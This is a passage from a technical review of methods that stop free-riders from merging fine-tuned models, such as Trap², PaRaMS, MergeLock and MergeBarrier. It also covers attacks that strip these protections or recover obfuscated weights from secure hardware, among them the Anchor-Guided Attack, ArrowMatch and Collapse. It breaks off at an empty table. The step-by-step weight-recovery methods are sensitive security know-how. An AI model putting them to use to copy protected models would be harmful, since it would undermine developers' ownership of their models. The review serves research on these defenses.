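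The PaRaMS test used scaling factors between 0.5 and 1.5, which would do little to disrupt averaging even on complete weights. Larger factors might disrupt merging more, but they would also leave larger uncancelled terms in the adapter. On ViT-L/14, the factors tested already cut the house-number adapter's standalone accuracy from 97.8 to 43.8 percent.

### The training objective

Trap² doesn't disguise anything. It changes which update the developer ends up with. Multiply the update by a scale s, so that the model's weights are W₀ + s·ΔW. At s = 0 this is the base model, and at s = 1 it is the fine-tuned model that the developer wants people to use. If L(s) is the average loss at scale s, the developer minimizes

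J = L(1) − λ × average of w(s)·L(s) over other scales

The first term rewards good performance at full strength, and the second rewards bad performance at every other strength. The number λ sets the balance between them, and λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. For the image adapters, Jang and colleagues chose a λ of 0.01 or 0.001 for each dataset by testing both on validation images.

Training repeats five steps:

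1. Take a batch of training examples and calculate the loss at s = 1.
2. Draw a random scale, either between 0.05 and 0.95 or between 1.05 and 2.
3. Calculate the loss on the same batch with the update multiplied by that scale, then multiply this loss by w(s).
4. Multiply the result by λ and subtract it from the loss at s = 1.
5. Adjust the update, but not the base model, to reduce the total.

The gap around 1 keeps the two terms from conflicting, since a network can hardly work at s = 1 and fail at s = 1.001. A small change to ΔW changes the weights by s times as much, so by the chain rule, a scale of 0.1 makes the training signal a tenth as strong as it would otherwise be. The weighting w(s) = 1/s cancels this factor. For full fine-tuning, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from the current weights at each step and treats the difference as ΔW.

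It may seem odd that an update can work at full strength, do no harm at zero strength and fail in between. The paper doesn't examine what its adapters learn, but a small example shows that it is possible. Suppose the base model has a query weight of 0 and a key weight of 4, and the adapter adds 10 to the first and −4 to the second. With an input of 1, their contribution to the attention score at scale s is

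10s × (4 − 4s) = 40s(1 − s)

This is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, but 10 at s = 0.5, which is enough to redirect nearly all of a head's attention. Training can produce combinations like this because a transformer multiplies adjusted weights together in many places.

### Why averaging resembles rescaling

Averaging N adapters gives the weights

W₀ + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_N)/N

Each update therefore enters the merge at a scale of 1/N, or 0.5 for two adapters and 0.125 for eight. Task arithmetic also rescales updates, using a coefficient the free-rider picks. The main attraction of the method is that a developer can train against rescaling without knowing which other models a free-rider will use. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Trap² adapters collapsed even at a scale of 1/2, while ordinary adapters remained fairly stable as N increased.

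Rescaling is only a proxy for a real merge because it leaves out the other updates. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) offers some independent evidence about how good a proxy it is. The paper trains a watermark to survive merging by repeatedly merging the model with its unwatermarked base, which is the same operation as rescaling the update. It reports that merging with the base usually harms the watermark most. This supports training against rescaling, but Trap² is meant to make merging do damage. If this finding carries over, merges with other models could be somewhat less destructive than the rescaling test suggests. *MergOPT* has the opposite aim to Trap². It adds merge-like shifts to the weights during fine-tuning so that models stay stable when merged.

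Jang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the damage from shrinking an update:

L(s) − L(1) ≥ (μ/2)(1 − s)² − ε(1 − s)

Here ε limits how steep the loss curve is at s = 1, and μ is the least amount by which the curve bends upward anywhere between s and 1. The bound requires the curve to bend upward over that whole range. But at s = 0 every adapter gives the base model, whose loss the developer can't change. If the loss rises above that level at some intermediate scale, it has to fall back to it as s drops to zero, so the curve must bend downward somewhere. The theorem can describe the steep rise just below full strength, but it may not apply at s = 0.125, the scale that results from averaging eight adapters.

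### Results on image models

In the main tests, the group merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones and averaged the merged model's accuracy over all eight tasks. They repeated this with each adapter protected in turn. The table shows the averages for task arithmetic and for TSV, which reduces each update to its main directions and makes those directions perpendicular before combining them.

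| Model and release | Base model | Alone, no defense | Alone, Trap² | Task arithmetic, no defense | Task arithmetic, Trap² | TSV, no defense | TSV, Trap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, adapter | 42.5% | 88.12% | 88.13% | 48.3% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 24.8% |
| ViT-L/14, adapter | 60.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| ConvNeXt, adapter | 54.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% | 65.1% | 14.1% |
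| ViT-B/32, full model | 42.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 62.4% | 38.2% |

Trap² barely reduced standalone accuracy. The largest loss for a single adapter was 2.6 points, on textures with ViT-B/32. ConvNeXt is the most distinctive case because it is a convolutional network without attention heads, so attention-based defenses cannot be applied to it.

The unprotected merges were surprisingly weak. Task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 adapters scored only 5.8 points above the base model, and on ConvNeXt it scored below the base model. A free-rider would have gained little from these merges even without a defense. The use of adapters can't fully explain this, because merging fully fine-tuned models reached only 50.0 percent, compared with 67.2 percent in Guo and colleagues' experiments on the same architecture. Guo's team used the SUN397 scenes in place of the aircraft, but that can't explain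 the whole gap either, because their average would still have been 59.5 percent if their merged model had scored zero on SUN397.

The car adapter's standalone accuracy of 99.5 percent without any defense is also unexplained. Guo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 scored 76.4 percent on the same dataset. A gap this large may mean that some test images were also used for training. That overlap wouldn't bias the comparison between protected and unprotected adapters, but adapters that have memorized their images might merge unusually badly.

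The results are more convincing for merges that worked well without the defense, because Trap² removed gains that a free-rider would have wanted. With TSV, it lowered the average from 72.4 to 42.0 percent on ViT-L/14 and from 65.1 to 14.1 percent on ConvNeXt.

CART, which measures each model's changes from the average of all the models instead of from the base, worked best for the free-rider. With CART, merges that included a protected ViT-B/32 adapter averaged between 41.0 and 41.6 percent, slightly below the base model's 42.5 percent. Every merging method averaged below the base model on all three architectures. Some adapters did less damage. With the aircraft adapter protected, for example, CART's merged model averaged about 44 percent.

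### Damage to the other models

These averages show that Trap² damages the other adapters' skills. The protected task is only one of the eight, so losing it completely would lower the average by at most 12.5 points, but the average for ViT-B/32 adapters fell by 25.2. At least half of the drop must therefore have come from the seven tasks whose adapters had no protection. Because the averages combine all eight tasks, they don't show how much of the protected skill survived.

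When the group merged pairs of adapters with a coefficient of 0.8 for each, the protected skill collapsed and the other adapter's skill often suffered too. This is probably because a merged network runs every image through the same weights. If scaled-down changes from a traffic-sign adapter disrupt an attention layer, they also affect how the network processes pictures of cars.

Jang and colleagues relate this damage to how far apart the two adapters are. If V is the difference between their updates, averaging them raises the loss on the first adapter's task by at least

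(μ/8)‖V‖² − (ε/2)‖V‖

where μ is now the average curvature of the loss along the path between them and ε limits its slope at the start. If the slope is zero, this is just Taylor's theorem, with μ defined to make the two sides equal. It therefore can't predict the damage unless someone measures the curvature first. The stronger evidence is a correlation of about 0.75 between the distance and the rise in loss, over 56 pairs of adapters.

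Trap² is closer to PaRaMS and MergeLock than to MergeGuard in its effect on the free-rider's own skill, which MergeGuard sometimes left nearly intact. Damage to that skill discourages merging, but it could also harm people who don't know that an adapter is protected. Jang and colleagues recommend that developers attach a short note saying that the adapter is for standalone use and may be unreliable when merged.

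Existing checks might not catch an unlabeled Trap² adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) screens public adapters by checking that they were made for the right base model and that their updates aren't negligibly small. Among candidates for one Llama model, it rejected an adapter made for an earlier version and another whose update had a size of 0.02. The updates of the four it accepted ranged from 1.07 to 16.62. A Trap² adapter would probably pass both checks, since neither involves running it at another strength. Running it once at half strength would expose it, because ordinary adapters usually still work at that strength.

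### What the coefficient search tests

Jang and colleagues searched for the merging coefficient that worked best for the free-rider on validation images. They started at 0.1 and went up in steps of 0.1, stopping at 10 or once ten values in a row brought no improvement, and they always included 1. For TIES and DARE they also tried different pruning levels. They describe the results as optimistic for the free-rider.

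This shows that no single strength applied to every adapter makes the merge work. But the search never tried 0, which would have returned the base model, which scores 42.5 percent. The 23.1 percent is therefore the best result for a free-rider who includes the protected adapter, and it would be better to leave that adapter out.

A more important omission is that all eight adapters shared one coefficient. The protected adapter works at a scale of 1, so a free-rider would naturally keep it there and add the others at, say, 0.3 each. Sharing a coefficient means the other seven are also set to 1, which is usually too much even for an ordinary merge. The two-adapter tests don't fill this gap, because some used 0.8 for both adapters and the others interpolated linearly between the two, so strengthening one always weakened the other.

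It isn't clear that separate coefficients would succeed. In the small example above, the full-strength adapter leaves a query weight of 10 and a key weight of 0. If another adapter raises the key weight by 0.1, the attention score changes by 1. So an update that is fragile under rescaling could also be fragile under small additions. But the training objective never includes another model's update, so it doesn't directly reward that fragility. Testing this would take only the adapters the group already had and a few minutes of computing.

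### Mergers that use data to choose the weights

Jang and colleagues also tried two merging methods that use 100 images from each task. RegMean works on one layer at a time and looks for the merged weights W that best reproduce each model's outputs:

minimize ‖WX₁ − W₁X₁‖² + … + ‖WX_N − W_NX_N‖²

Here W₁ is the first model's weights for the layer, and X₁ is the signals that reach it when that model processes its own images. The solution has an exact formula, so RegMean needs no training. Its weakness is that merging the early layers changes the signals that later layers receive. Chain-of-Merges corrects for this by recalculating the signals after it merges each layer.

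| Merging method | No defense | Trap² |
|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 49.1% | 9.5% |
| Chain-of-Merges | 64.8% | 32.3% |

The Chain-of-Merges result is useful evidence because the unprotected merge was 22 points better than the base model. The result ranged from 8.0 percent with the traffic-sign adapter protected to 49.4 percent with the aircraft adapter protected. Chain-of-Merges often gave the protected adapter at least as much weight as its unprotected counterpart, so it didn't learn to discount the adapter that was harming the merge.

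Both methods still calculate a kind of average, in which each model's share in a layer is a matrix instead of a single number. The shares add up to the identity matrix, so giving one update more influence leaves less for the others. Neither method measures the merged model's accuracy while choosing the shares. A free-rider with 100 labeled images per task could do that, trying a separate coefficient for each adapter and keeping whatever works. The group also tested distillation and further fine-tuning of the merged model, which require more than weight arithmetic.

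### Language models and training cost

The language test used Llama-3.1-8B with rank-32 adapters for two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and ASDiv. The group set λ to 0.01 and used the gentler weighting w(s) = 1/√s. On their own, protected adapters performed about as well as ordinary ones, but accuracy collapsed over a wide range of mixtures. In the published examples, averaging two unprotected adapters produced a model that answered both sample questions correctly. When one of the averaged adapters was protected, the model repeated number signs or fragments of mixed scripts instead of attempting an answer.

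This is a clear failure, but the test covers one model and one pair of very similar tasks. It doesn't show what happens when a free-rider merges many language adapters or combines different skills, such as mathematics and programming. The tests on QLoRA and DoRA, two variants of LoRA, also used only one pair of image tasks each. Jang and colleagues list testing on larger and more varied language models as future work.

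Trap² calculates the loss twice per step, which made each step take 1.72 times as long without using noticeably more memory. Even so, training with Trap² reached the same accuracy sooner than training without it on five of the eight datasets. The aircraft adapter took 5 minutes with Trap² and 33 without, while the car adapter took 140 minutes with Trap² and 38 without.

The apparent speedup is probably partly due to a weak baseline. In the timing test, the unprotected aircraft adapter never exceeded 38.1 percent accuracy on validation images, while an unprotected adapter in the main results reached 51.7 percent on test images. The timings also exclude the extra training runs needed to choose λ, which Jang and colleagues tune separately for each dataset, trying two values for image adapters and four for full models. Even so, a developer with enough compute to fine-tune a model probably has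 enough to protect it.

### No published attack so far

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published an attack on Trap², so all the evidence of its robustness comes from its designers. Guo and colleagues didn't include it in their June 2026 tests. Their attack reverses disguises, and a Trap² adapter has none, because its weights already line up with the base model's and anyone can read the update directly. Attackers would instead have to look for a way of merging that doesn't break the update.

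## Undoing the defenses by comparison with the base model (June 2026)

PaRaMS, MergeLock and MergeBarrier all disguise a fine-tuned model, but anyone can download the base model it came from. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues showed that a free-rider can remove the disguise by comparing the two. Their Anchor-Guided Attack uses the base model as a fixed reference point, or anchor, and calculates the change that brings the protected weights as close to it as possible. The attack uses no training data, and the free-rider doesn't have to know which models have a defense. After the attack, models protected by PaRaMS or MergeLock could be merged almost as well as unprotected ones.

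The PaRaMS paper had already reported realigning its protected models with the base model, and Wang and colleagues had tried the same with MergeLock. But the MergeLock test searched only for rotations, which can't undo a general matrix, whereas Guo and colleagues searched over all matrices.

### Why the disguise is thin

Let W be the base weights of one attention head, τ the head's task vector and P the developer's secret matrix. The published weights are then

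(W + τ)P = WP + τP

Guo and colleagues measured the two terms on the right in two image models and two language models. The first term was typically 100 to 1,000 times as large as the second. A protected matrix is therefore almost entirely a scrambled copy of a public one, with a small scrambled change added.

The change is small because fine-tuning builds on what the base model can already do. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) explains why even long further training leaves the weights lined up with the base model's. A change that preserves a network's function doesn't affect its loss, so the gradient never points along it and training doesn't move the weights that way. This is exact only for certain training algorithms and perfect numerical precision, but it holds well enough in practice for the paper's test of whether one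 language model descends from another. The test compares weights in much the same way as the attack, and it made no errors on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting such relationships.

### Solving for the secret matrix

Write W_ft for the fine-tuned weights W + τ and X for the published weights W_ft P. The free-rider looks for the matrix T that brings X closest to the base weights:

minimize ‖XT − W‖²

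This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, T = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀW. The recovered weights are XT. The same method works for the keys and values, and for the output matrix after transposing it.

Suppose a head has only one column of weights, so that P and T are single numbers. The base column is (3, 4), fine-tuning changes it to (2.6, 4.3), and the developer multiplies it by 10 and publishes (26, 43). The free-rider calculates

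T = (26 × 3 + 43 × 4) / (26² + 43²) = 250 / 2525 ≈ 0.099

and recovers about (2.57, 4.26). Fine-tuning had moved the column by a distance of 0.5, and the recovered column is only 0.05 away from the fine-tuned one.

If fine-tuning had instead changed the column to (3.3, 4.4), the developer would publish (33, 44), the free-rider would find T = 1/11, and the recovered column would be (3, 4), the same as the base. Fine-tuning had made the column 10 percent longer without changing its direction. The free-rider can't distinguish this change from the developer's rescaling, so the attack removes both.

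The general result follows by substituting W_ft P for X. The secret matrix cancels, leaving

XT = W_ft(W_ftᵀW_ft)⁻¹W_ftᵀW = ΠW

Here Π is the projection onto the column space of W_ft, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of its columns can produce. W equals W_ft − τ, and Π leaves W_ft unchanged, so

ΠW = W_ft − Πτ

The attack therefore loses the part of the task vector that lies in the fine-tuned matrix's column space, and keeps the rest.

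A ViT-B/32 head has 64 columns of 768 numbers, so its column space covers 64 of 768 dimensions. If the task vector pointed in random directions, the attack would lose about a twelfth of the vector's squared length and keep about 96 percent of its length. Real task vectors aren't random, so this is only a rough guide to how little the attack might lose.

P doesn't appear in the final formula, so the developer can't improve the defense by choosing a larger or more complicated matrix. The experiments on ViT-L/14 confirm this. The merged accuracies after attacking PaRaMS and MergeLock differ by at most 0.01 points on each of the eight tasks, even though MergeLock's matrices are far more general. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe MergeLock's matrices as orthogonal, but the error is harmless because the attack would give the same result for any invertible matrix.

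### What the error bound leaves open

Guo and colleagues prove that the recovery error is never larger than the task vector:

‖Πτ‖ ≤ ‖τ‖

They argue that this explains the attack's success, because the task vector is at most about 1 percent of the size of the weights. But the base model is also exactly ‖τ‖ away from the fine-tuned one, so a free-rider could simply keep the base model and satisfy the bound while gaining nothing. That small difference in weights contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning. ViT-L/14, for example, recognizes 50.6 percent of traffic signs before fine-tuning and 99.2 percent after it.

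The theorem covers a case in which recovery fails completely. It applies to any matrix with independent columns, including invertible square matrices. The columns of an invertible square matrix span the whole space, so Π changes nothing and the attack returns the base weights exactly. A free-rider could easily cause this by accident. The query weights of all 12 heads in a ViT-B/32 layer form a 768 by 768 matrix, so fitting all the heads at once would recover only the base model. Fitting each head separately avoids the problem.

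The results suggest that Guo and colleagues fitted the heads separately, although the proof doesn't mention heads and the ablations in the supplement vary only the settings of a countermeasure. In one test on ViT-B/32, they applied both MergeLock and MergeBarrier, then replaced the protected model's feed-forward layers with the base model's before merging. The merged model could then get the protected skill almost only from the recovered attention weights. It averaged 60.66 percent on the protected tasks, compared with 67.23 percent for an undefended merge and 48.3 percent for the base model alone.

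Those extra 12 points probably don't come from the other models in the merge. When Chen and colleagues tested the Unmask attack on MergeGuard, they accidentally left the protected model out of the merge, and accuracy was about the same as the base model's. The attack therefore seems to recover what fine-tuning changed in the attention weights, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Putting the neurons back in order

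The attack undoes PaRaMS's shuffling of the feed-forward neurons by pairing each protected neuron with the base neuron whose weights point in the most similar direction, much as the earlier realignment test did. This matching can put every neuron back in its place, which restores the layer's whole task vector.

Guo and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this. Let W now be the feed-forward weights, and let δ be the smallest distance between W and any reordering of it. The attack recovers the exact order if

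‖τ‖ < δ/2

In the correct order, the protected weights are a distance of ‖τ‖ from the base weights. In any wrong order, they are at least δ − ‖τ‖ away, by the triangle inequality. So if ‖τ‖ is less than δ/2, the correct order is the one closest to the base weights.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because it compares the change to a whole layer with the difference between its two most similar neurons. If the weight vectors of the 3,072 hidden neurons in a ViT-B/32 layer all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, δ would be 2, and the task vector's norm would have to be less than about 1.8 percent of the norm of the layer's weights. Typical task vectors are small enough, but the condition could fail if two neurons were nearly identical.

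The attack may still succeed when the condition isn't met, though. With this distance measure, swapping two neurons improves the fit only if fine-tuning moved them relative to each other by more than the distance between them. Confusing two nearly identical neurons would also do little harm.

Earlier measurements on a related problem suggest that mistakes are rare. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the columns of fine-tuned weight matrices with those of the public models they came from. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The average distance between a fine-tuned column and its original was 0.0006, while the distance to the next-closest column was 0.80.

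### How much the attack recovered

In the main tests, Guo and colleagues protected one model at a time, applied their attack to every model in the merge, and measured the merged model's accuracy on the protected model's task. On ViT-B/32, merges with a MergeLock-protected model averaged 5.10 percent before the attack and 66.39 percent after it, just short of the 67.23 percent for undefended merges. The table gives the averages for three other models. The Qwen2-7B average combines a win rate for following instructions with scores in mathematics and programming.

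| Defense | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, attacked | GPT-2 | GPT-2, attacked | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.58% | – | 68.79% | – | 49.10 | – |
| PaRaMS | 6.05% | 82.72% | 51.44% | 67.22% | 3.08 | 48.93 |
| MergeLock | 4.27% | 82.72% | 54.80% | 67.38% | 2.26 | 49.01 |
| MergeBarrier | 7.00% | 80.05% | 50.69% | 59.86% | 15.80 | 47.09 |

The attack raised the merged accuracy of a MergeLock-protected Qwen2-7B on GSM8K math problems from 2.12 to 66.54 percent, compared with 66.79 percent for an undefended merge. The result doesn't show whether the locked model worked on its own with rotary position embeddings, because the attack removes the secret matrices whether or not they cancelled out inside the network.

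Deleting some of the weights, as the extended version of PaRaMS does, didn't help much either. The average on Qwen2-7B rose from 3.07 to 47.79 after the attack.

The result also holds for LOT, a more recent merging method. On ViT-B/32, LOT merges averaged 79.16 percent with no defense, 4.85 percent with MergeLock, and 78.36 percent after the attack removed the lock.

A free-rider can attack every model with almost no loss of accuracy. Undefended ViT-B/32 models averaged 88.81 percent standalone accuracy both before and after the attack. The merged models also kept the free-rider's own skills. When Guo and colleagues averaged accuracy over all eight tasks instead of only the protected one, merges with an attacked MergeLock model scored 67.17 percent, compared with 67.23 percent for merges with an undefended model.

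Stacking defenses didn't help. Multiplying by two invertible matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by a single invertible matrix, so the attack removes both defenses at once. With PaRaMS and MergeLock together, ViT-B/32 merges recovered to 66.39 percent, the same as with MergeLock alone.

### MergeBarrier and MergeGuard

MergeBarrier resists the attack somewhat better because its polynomial feed-forward layers have no neurons in the usual form to match with the base model's. Guo and colleagues replaced those layers with the base model's and recovered just the attention weights, which is probably why accuracy on ViT-L/14 reached only 80.05 percent. When they combined MergeBarrier with either or both of the other two defenses on ViT-B/32, accuracy after the attack was about 60.7 percent.

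The loss was greater on GPT-2. Sentiment classification scored 79.24 percent in undefended merges, 56.99 percent with MergeBarrier, and 52.64 percent after the attack, which is about the same as guessing. The feed-forward layers may hold most of that skill. But a developer couldn't rely on the attack failing, because the other six language tasks all came within about 12 points of their undefended scores, four of them within 10.

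The attack's effect on MergeGuard is more surprising, because MergeGuard has no secret matrix to remove. The attack raised average merged accuracy from 33.97 to 50.56 percent on ViT-B/32 and from 43.41 to 63.60 percent on ViT-L/14. Recovery was very uneven across tasks. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on aerial scenes rose from 29.54 to 59.91 percent, almost the same as with no defense, but accuracy on cars rose only from 28.49 to 34.26 percent.

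The projection formula suggests an explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. MergeGuard's training penalty pulls all the weights toward zero. Shrinking a whole column leaves its direction unchanged, so the attack cancels the shrinkage as it cancelled the 10 percent lengthening in the example above. If this is what happened, it supports the idea that MergeGuard disrupts merges mainly by disturbing the pretrained weights. The attack has no matching correction for shrunken feed-forward weights, which could explain why recovery was incomplete.

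Even after the attack, MergeGuard denies the free-rider most of the benefit of merging. The attacked merge averaged 50.56 percent on ViT-B/32, only about two points above the base model, and its average on ViT-L/14 was slightly below the base model's 65.1 percent. However, whether the defense holds depends on the task. On satellite images, the attacked ViT-L/14 merge scored 90.47 percent, compared with the base model's 62.7 percent.

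### Training the weights away from the base model

Guo and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF). They reason that the attack works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little, so the developer should move them farther. During fine-tuning, ARF penalizes attention weights that stay too close to the base model's. The developer then multiplies the attention weights by secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock. According to the paper, the feed-forward layers need no extra training penalty because the neuron matching depends on direction, and a change in length would not affect it.

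The penalty for each attention matrix, as printed, is

min(0, ρ‖W‖ − ‖τ‖)

where ρ = 0.05 sets the target distance at 5 percent of the size of the base weights. This must be a misprint for max. Suppose the base weights have size 100, so the target distance is 5. If fine-tuning has moved them by 1, max gives a penalty of 4, which training can reduce by moving the weights farther away. But min gives 0, so nothing pushes them. If they have moved by 8, max gives 0 and the push stops, as the paper's description requires, while min gives −3 and rewards them for moving ever farther. A developer who used the printed formula would probably get ordinary fine-tuning, because task vectors rarely reach 5 percent without a push.

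| Model | Alone, no defense | Alone, ARF | Merged, no defense | Merged, ARF | Merged, ARF attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 88.81% | 88.11% | 67.23% | 4.63% | 27.42% |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.31% | 93.69% | 84.58% | 4.53% | 29.26% |
| GPT-2 | 81.94% | 80.95% | 68.79% | 52.27% | 54.91% |

ARF lowers standalone accuracy by about a percentage point or less, and the attack no longer helps the free-rider. On ViT-B/32, accuracy after the attack is 27.42 percent, far below the base model's 48.3 percent. ARF also withstood the attack with two other merging methods, with accuracy at 28.17 percent for CAT and 34.28 percent for LOT.

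It is less clear why ARF works. The share of the task vector that the attack loses depends mainly on the vector's direction, not its size, so making every change ten times as large would make the part that the attack keeps about ten times as large. The published tests are consistent with this. Raising ρ from 0.02 to 0.08 quadruples the target distance, but it lowered accuracy after the attack only from 28.75 to 26.36 percent.

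The penalty may encourage changes within the column space, such as lengthening all of a head's queries, which the attack then discards. Or models so far from the base may merge badly even without the secret matrices. All the published results are for the penalty and the secret matrices together, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Merging ARF models without the secret matrices would help distinguish them, as would testing how well an attacked ARF model works by itself. The supplement reports that second test for the older defenses but not for ARF.

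ARF has also been tested only against the attack it was designed to stop. In a model without rotary position embeddings, a free-rider could solve for T using the query weights alone, then multiply the key weights by the transpose of T⁻¹ instead of fitting them separately. The two matrices would cancel in the attention scores, and the same method works for the value and output weights. The recovered model would then give exactly the same outputs as the protected one, however far fine-tuning had moved the weights. It might still not merge well, but the free-rider would no longer lose part of the task vector's effect.

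A free-rider could also take a cruder approach, discarding the attention weights and merging only the feed-forward changes, because ARF's penalty doesn't apply to the feed-forward layers and its secret matrices don't disguise them. Guo and colleagues don't report testing either approach.

### The same comparison on secure hardware

Research on secure hardware had already produced very similar attacks. Some companies install their models on customers' phones or other devices, where the owner could copy the weights. They can hide the weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the owner can't read. But running a whole model there can be up to 50 times slower. Many systems therefore scramble the weights, run the large matrix multiplications on an ordinary graphics processor, and correct the results in the TEE.

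This gives the defender more freedom than the publisher of an unmergeable model has. The TEE keeps the key and can undo the scrambling at every step, so the scrambling doesn't have to cancel inside the network. But the attacker, like a free-rider, can usually compare the scrambled weights with a public base model, since most of these models are fine-tuned from one.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five ways of dividing a model between a TEE and a graphics processor, including ShadowNet, which shuffles and transforms the weights it exposes. The researchers used public models to help them build working copies of the hidden ones. Their copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies built when the TEE hid the whole model. With no protection, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate, so the exposed weights revealed most of what the systems were supposed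 to hide.

*Game of Arrows* turned the comparison with the public model into a general attack called ArrowMatch. Shuffling changes the position of a column of weights and rescaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. ArrowMatch pairs each scrambled column with the public column that points in the most similar direction, then uses the public column's length to estimate the scale. Finally, it briefly trains the result on less than 1 percent of the original amount of training data.

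The attack put more than 99 percent of the columns back in the right place. In one test, it copied an image classifier that the defender had disguised only by shuffling. The copy scored 89.89 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.76 percent for a copy made from the plain weights and 44.08 percent for one made without any private weights.

TSQP, one of the five defenses ArrowMatch broke, resembles ARF. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes the private weights away from the public ones. On the same CIFAR-100 task, ArrowMatch still produced a copy with 86.77 percent accuracy. *Game of Arrows* attributes this to a limit on how hard the developer can push the weights apart before the model loses accuracy. The result doesn't carry over directly to ARF, which uses a full secret matrix where TSQP uses only a simple rescaling. But it is a reason to doubt that a modest distance from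 the base model will stop an attacker for long.

The same paper proposed a stronger defense, ArrowCloak, which hides the directions too. Before shuffling, it replaces each column w with

pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret vector that all the columns share. The TEE can subtract the effect of v cheaply. ArrowMatch did little better against this than an attacker who had no weights at all.

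In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues) broke ArrowCloak. Every column contains some multiple of the same v, so v is the dominant direction in the scrambled matrix, and a standard matrix decomposition finds it. The attacker removes that direction from both the scrambled and the public columns, matches what remains, and uses least squares to estimate p and the multiple of v in each column. Subtracting the v term and dividing by p recovers the private column.

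The attack recovered the correct position of at least 99.92 percent of the columns. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54 percent of test inputs. The attack used no training data and had no access to the original model's answers. It probably keeps more of the fine-tuning than Guo and colleagues' attack because it fits only two numbers per column, whereas theirs fits 64 per column in a ViT-B/32 head. Fitting more numbers can remove more of the fine-tuning along with the disguise.

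ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning With Errors, the cryptographic problem that MergeBarrier's designers also invoked. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues found three flaws in this argument. The reduction runs in the wrong direction, as MergeBarrier's does. Converting the weights to whole numbers leaves an extra scaling factor in the equation, and taking remainders doesn't remove it. Finally, the known matrix and the errors both depend on the private weights, but Learning With Errors requires the errors to be independent of the matrix.

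Using many shared vectors instead of one weakens the attack. In a test on a sentiment classifier, raising the number from 64 to 512 reduced agreement with the original model from 95.53 to 48.05 percent, even though the attack still put 99.98 percent of the columns in the right place. However, the TEE has to do more work to subtract all those vectors. An unmergeable model can't use this defense, because anyone running the published weights would need the key to correct the outputs.

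In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that many of these schemes use combinations of the same four operations: shuffling columns, rescaling them, changing a small number of individual weights, and adding a matrix built from a few shared vectors. No combination of these fully hides how the private columns relate to the public ones. The researchers' attack, Collapse, uses the remaining relationship to build accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and another scheme, LoRO. It also exploits the TEE's repeated key changes, which give the attacker several differently scrambled versions of the same weights.

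Zhou and colleagues then added two operations that mix the columns and rows. These lowered the average accuracy of Collapse's copies to about what an attacker could reach without the weights. But like ARF, the new defense has been tested only against the attack that inspired it, and its designers say they don't claim it is secure against others.

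## Fine-tuning, distillation and other routes around the defenses

A free-rider can get around a defense without removing it. They can fine-tune a broken merge until it works again, or train a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the protected model and then merge the copy. They can also avoid merging by training the protected model further on a second task, or by keeping several models whole and sending each input to the right one. These routes matter most for MergeGuard and Trap², which don't rely on a disguise. PaRaMS and MergeLock do, and Guo and colleagues can strip it without any training.

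All of these routes except the last require some training, which the usual threat model assumes a free-rider can't afford. The protection the defenses offer therefore depends on how much training a free-rider would need.

### Fine-tuning a broken merge

Li and colleagues tested MergeBarrier against a free-rider who has some labeled examples of the protected task. They merged the protected model with others and fine-tuned the result on increasing amounts of labeled data, using two merging methods and two tasks. They report that the merged model improved only slightly, even with more data. When the model was protected with TaylorMLP instead, the method from which MergeBarrier takes its polynomials, the merged model recovered after minor fine-tuning.

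However, the two defenses already differed before any fine-tuning. Merging WizardMath with WizardLM by task arithmetic gave 55.25 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems under TaylorMLP and zero under MergeBarrier. TaylorMLP changes one matrix in each transformer block, and the free-rider in these tests had already replaced it with the base model's version, so there was little left to repair by fine-tuning. With MergeBarrier, the merged model's attention weights were scrambled as well.

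Li and colleagues also consider a free-rider who has too little data and tries to extract information about the training set from the model. They argue that MergeBarrier hinders this because the error in its polynomials acts like the random noise used in differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example can noticeably change the odds of any output. Their proof assumes that the error follows a bell curve. But a published model produces the same error every time it receives the same input, so the error isn't random and the guarantee doesn't follow.

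*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* gives more detail about its two recovery tests on Trap². Both allowed the free-rider 64 images from each of eight tasks, or 512 in all, though the paper doesn't state the number of training steps. One test was ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the merged model. The other used ProDistill, which learns how to combine the updates:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ ⊙ ΔW₁ + … + λ₈ ⊙ ΔW₈

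Here ΔW₁ is the first adapter's update, and ⊙ means that every weight in the update has its own coefficient. ProDistill adjusts the coefficients layer by layer until the merged model's internal signals resemble those of the separate adapters. The free-rider can get those signals by running each adapter alone, because a protected adapter works normally by itself.

The table shows average accuracy over all eight tasks on ViT-B/32, where the base model scores 42.5 percent. The last two columns show how much the result depended on which adapter was protected.

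| Method | No defense | Trap², average | Trap², worst for free-rider | Trap², best for free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
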